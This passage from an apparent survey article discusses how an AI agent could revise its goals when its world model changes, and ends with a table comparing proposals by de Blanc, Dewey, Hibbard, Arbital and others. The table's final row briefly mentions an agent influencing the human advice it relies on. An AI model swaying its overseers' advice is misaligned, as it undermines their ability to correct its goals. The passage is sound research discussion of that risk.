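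But to revise a goal, the agent needs to know what the old goal tracked and why somebody adopted it. If the owner wanted an unopened jar as a keepsake, putting it in the fridge wouldn't serve that purpose. De Blanc's utility function gives a number for each old state, and the numbers could be the same whether or not the jar was a keepsake. So the agent needs a record of where the goal came from as well as what happened to the jar. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, notes that a formal ontology can store a goal's provenance, priority and completion criteria, though it can't determine which values to adopt.

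Even a complete account of a goal's origin may not settle how to revise it. Arbital gives the example of Christian theology, which seems to have helped people turn against slavery. Someone who rejected the theology wouldn't want to discard every moral belief it had influenced. Yudkowsky leaves open whether to keep explicit moral theories wherever possible, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or start again from intuitions alone.

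The revised goal may also need a record of the past. If the food is safe only when it has spent less than two hours in a warm place, the agent needs to know how long it spent there, not just its present temperature.

Translation also involves value judgements. The old atomic model had one kind of carbon, but the nuclear model distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons. If the translation maps both to "carbon", the transferred goal counts diamonds made of either. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains share only some features of human brains. In both cases, the old concept was never tested on the new distinction.

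### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Input of the utility function | Past information kept | Treatment of open futures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State map (de Blanc) | The present state, translated into old states | Only what the new state contains | Averages over old states, without using later events | Can't distinguish a clean jar from a reclosed one |
| Rewards (AIXI) | Values in the reward channel | Whatever the sender of the reward remembers | The sender can wait for the outcome | The reward is only a proxy |
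| Interaction histories (Dewey) | All actions and observations | Everything the agent did and observed | Averages over complete histories | Leaves the interpretation of the history open |
| Specifications matched to a learned model (Hibbard) | The model inferred from the history | The history, though the model may omit parts of it | Depends on the model | A specification may match nothing in the model |
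| Old model for evaluation | The old state that fits the trace | The current old state | Guesses if the old model settles something early | Wrong explanations once its predictions fail |
| Rescuing the utility function (Arbital) | Whatever the old concept turns out to consist of | The goal's origin, if the agent has to go back to it | Not specified | No general way to find what the concept consists of |
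| Map between environments (*Technical model refinement formalism*) | An environment, which may be a moment or a history | Past values, if the features include time | Averages over environments that include the future | Doesn't define which extensions are natural |
| Relearning from examples (*Reward splintering for AI design*) | Features that fit the labelled examples | The examples | Acts conservatively or asks for advice | The agent may influence the advice |
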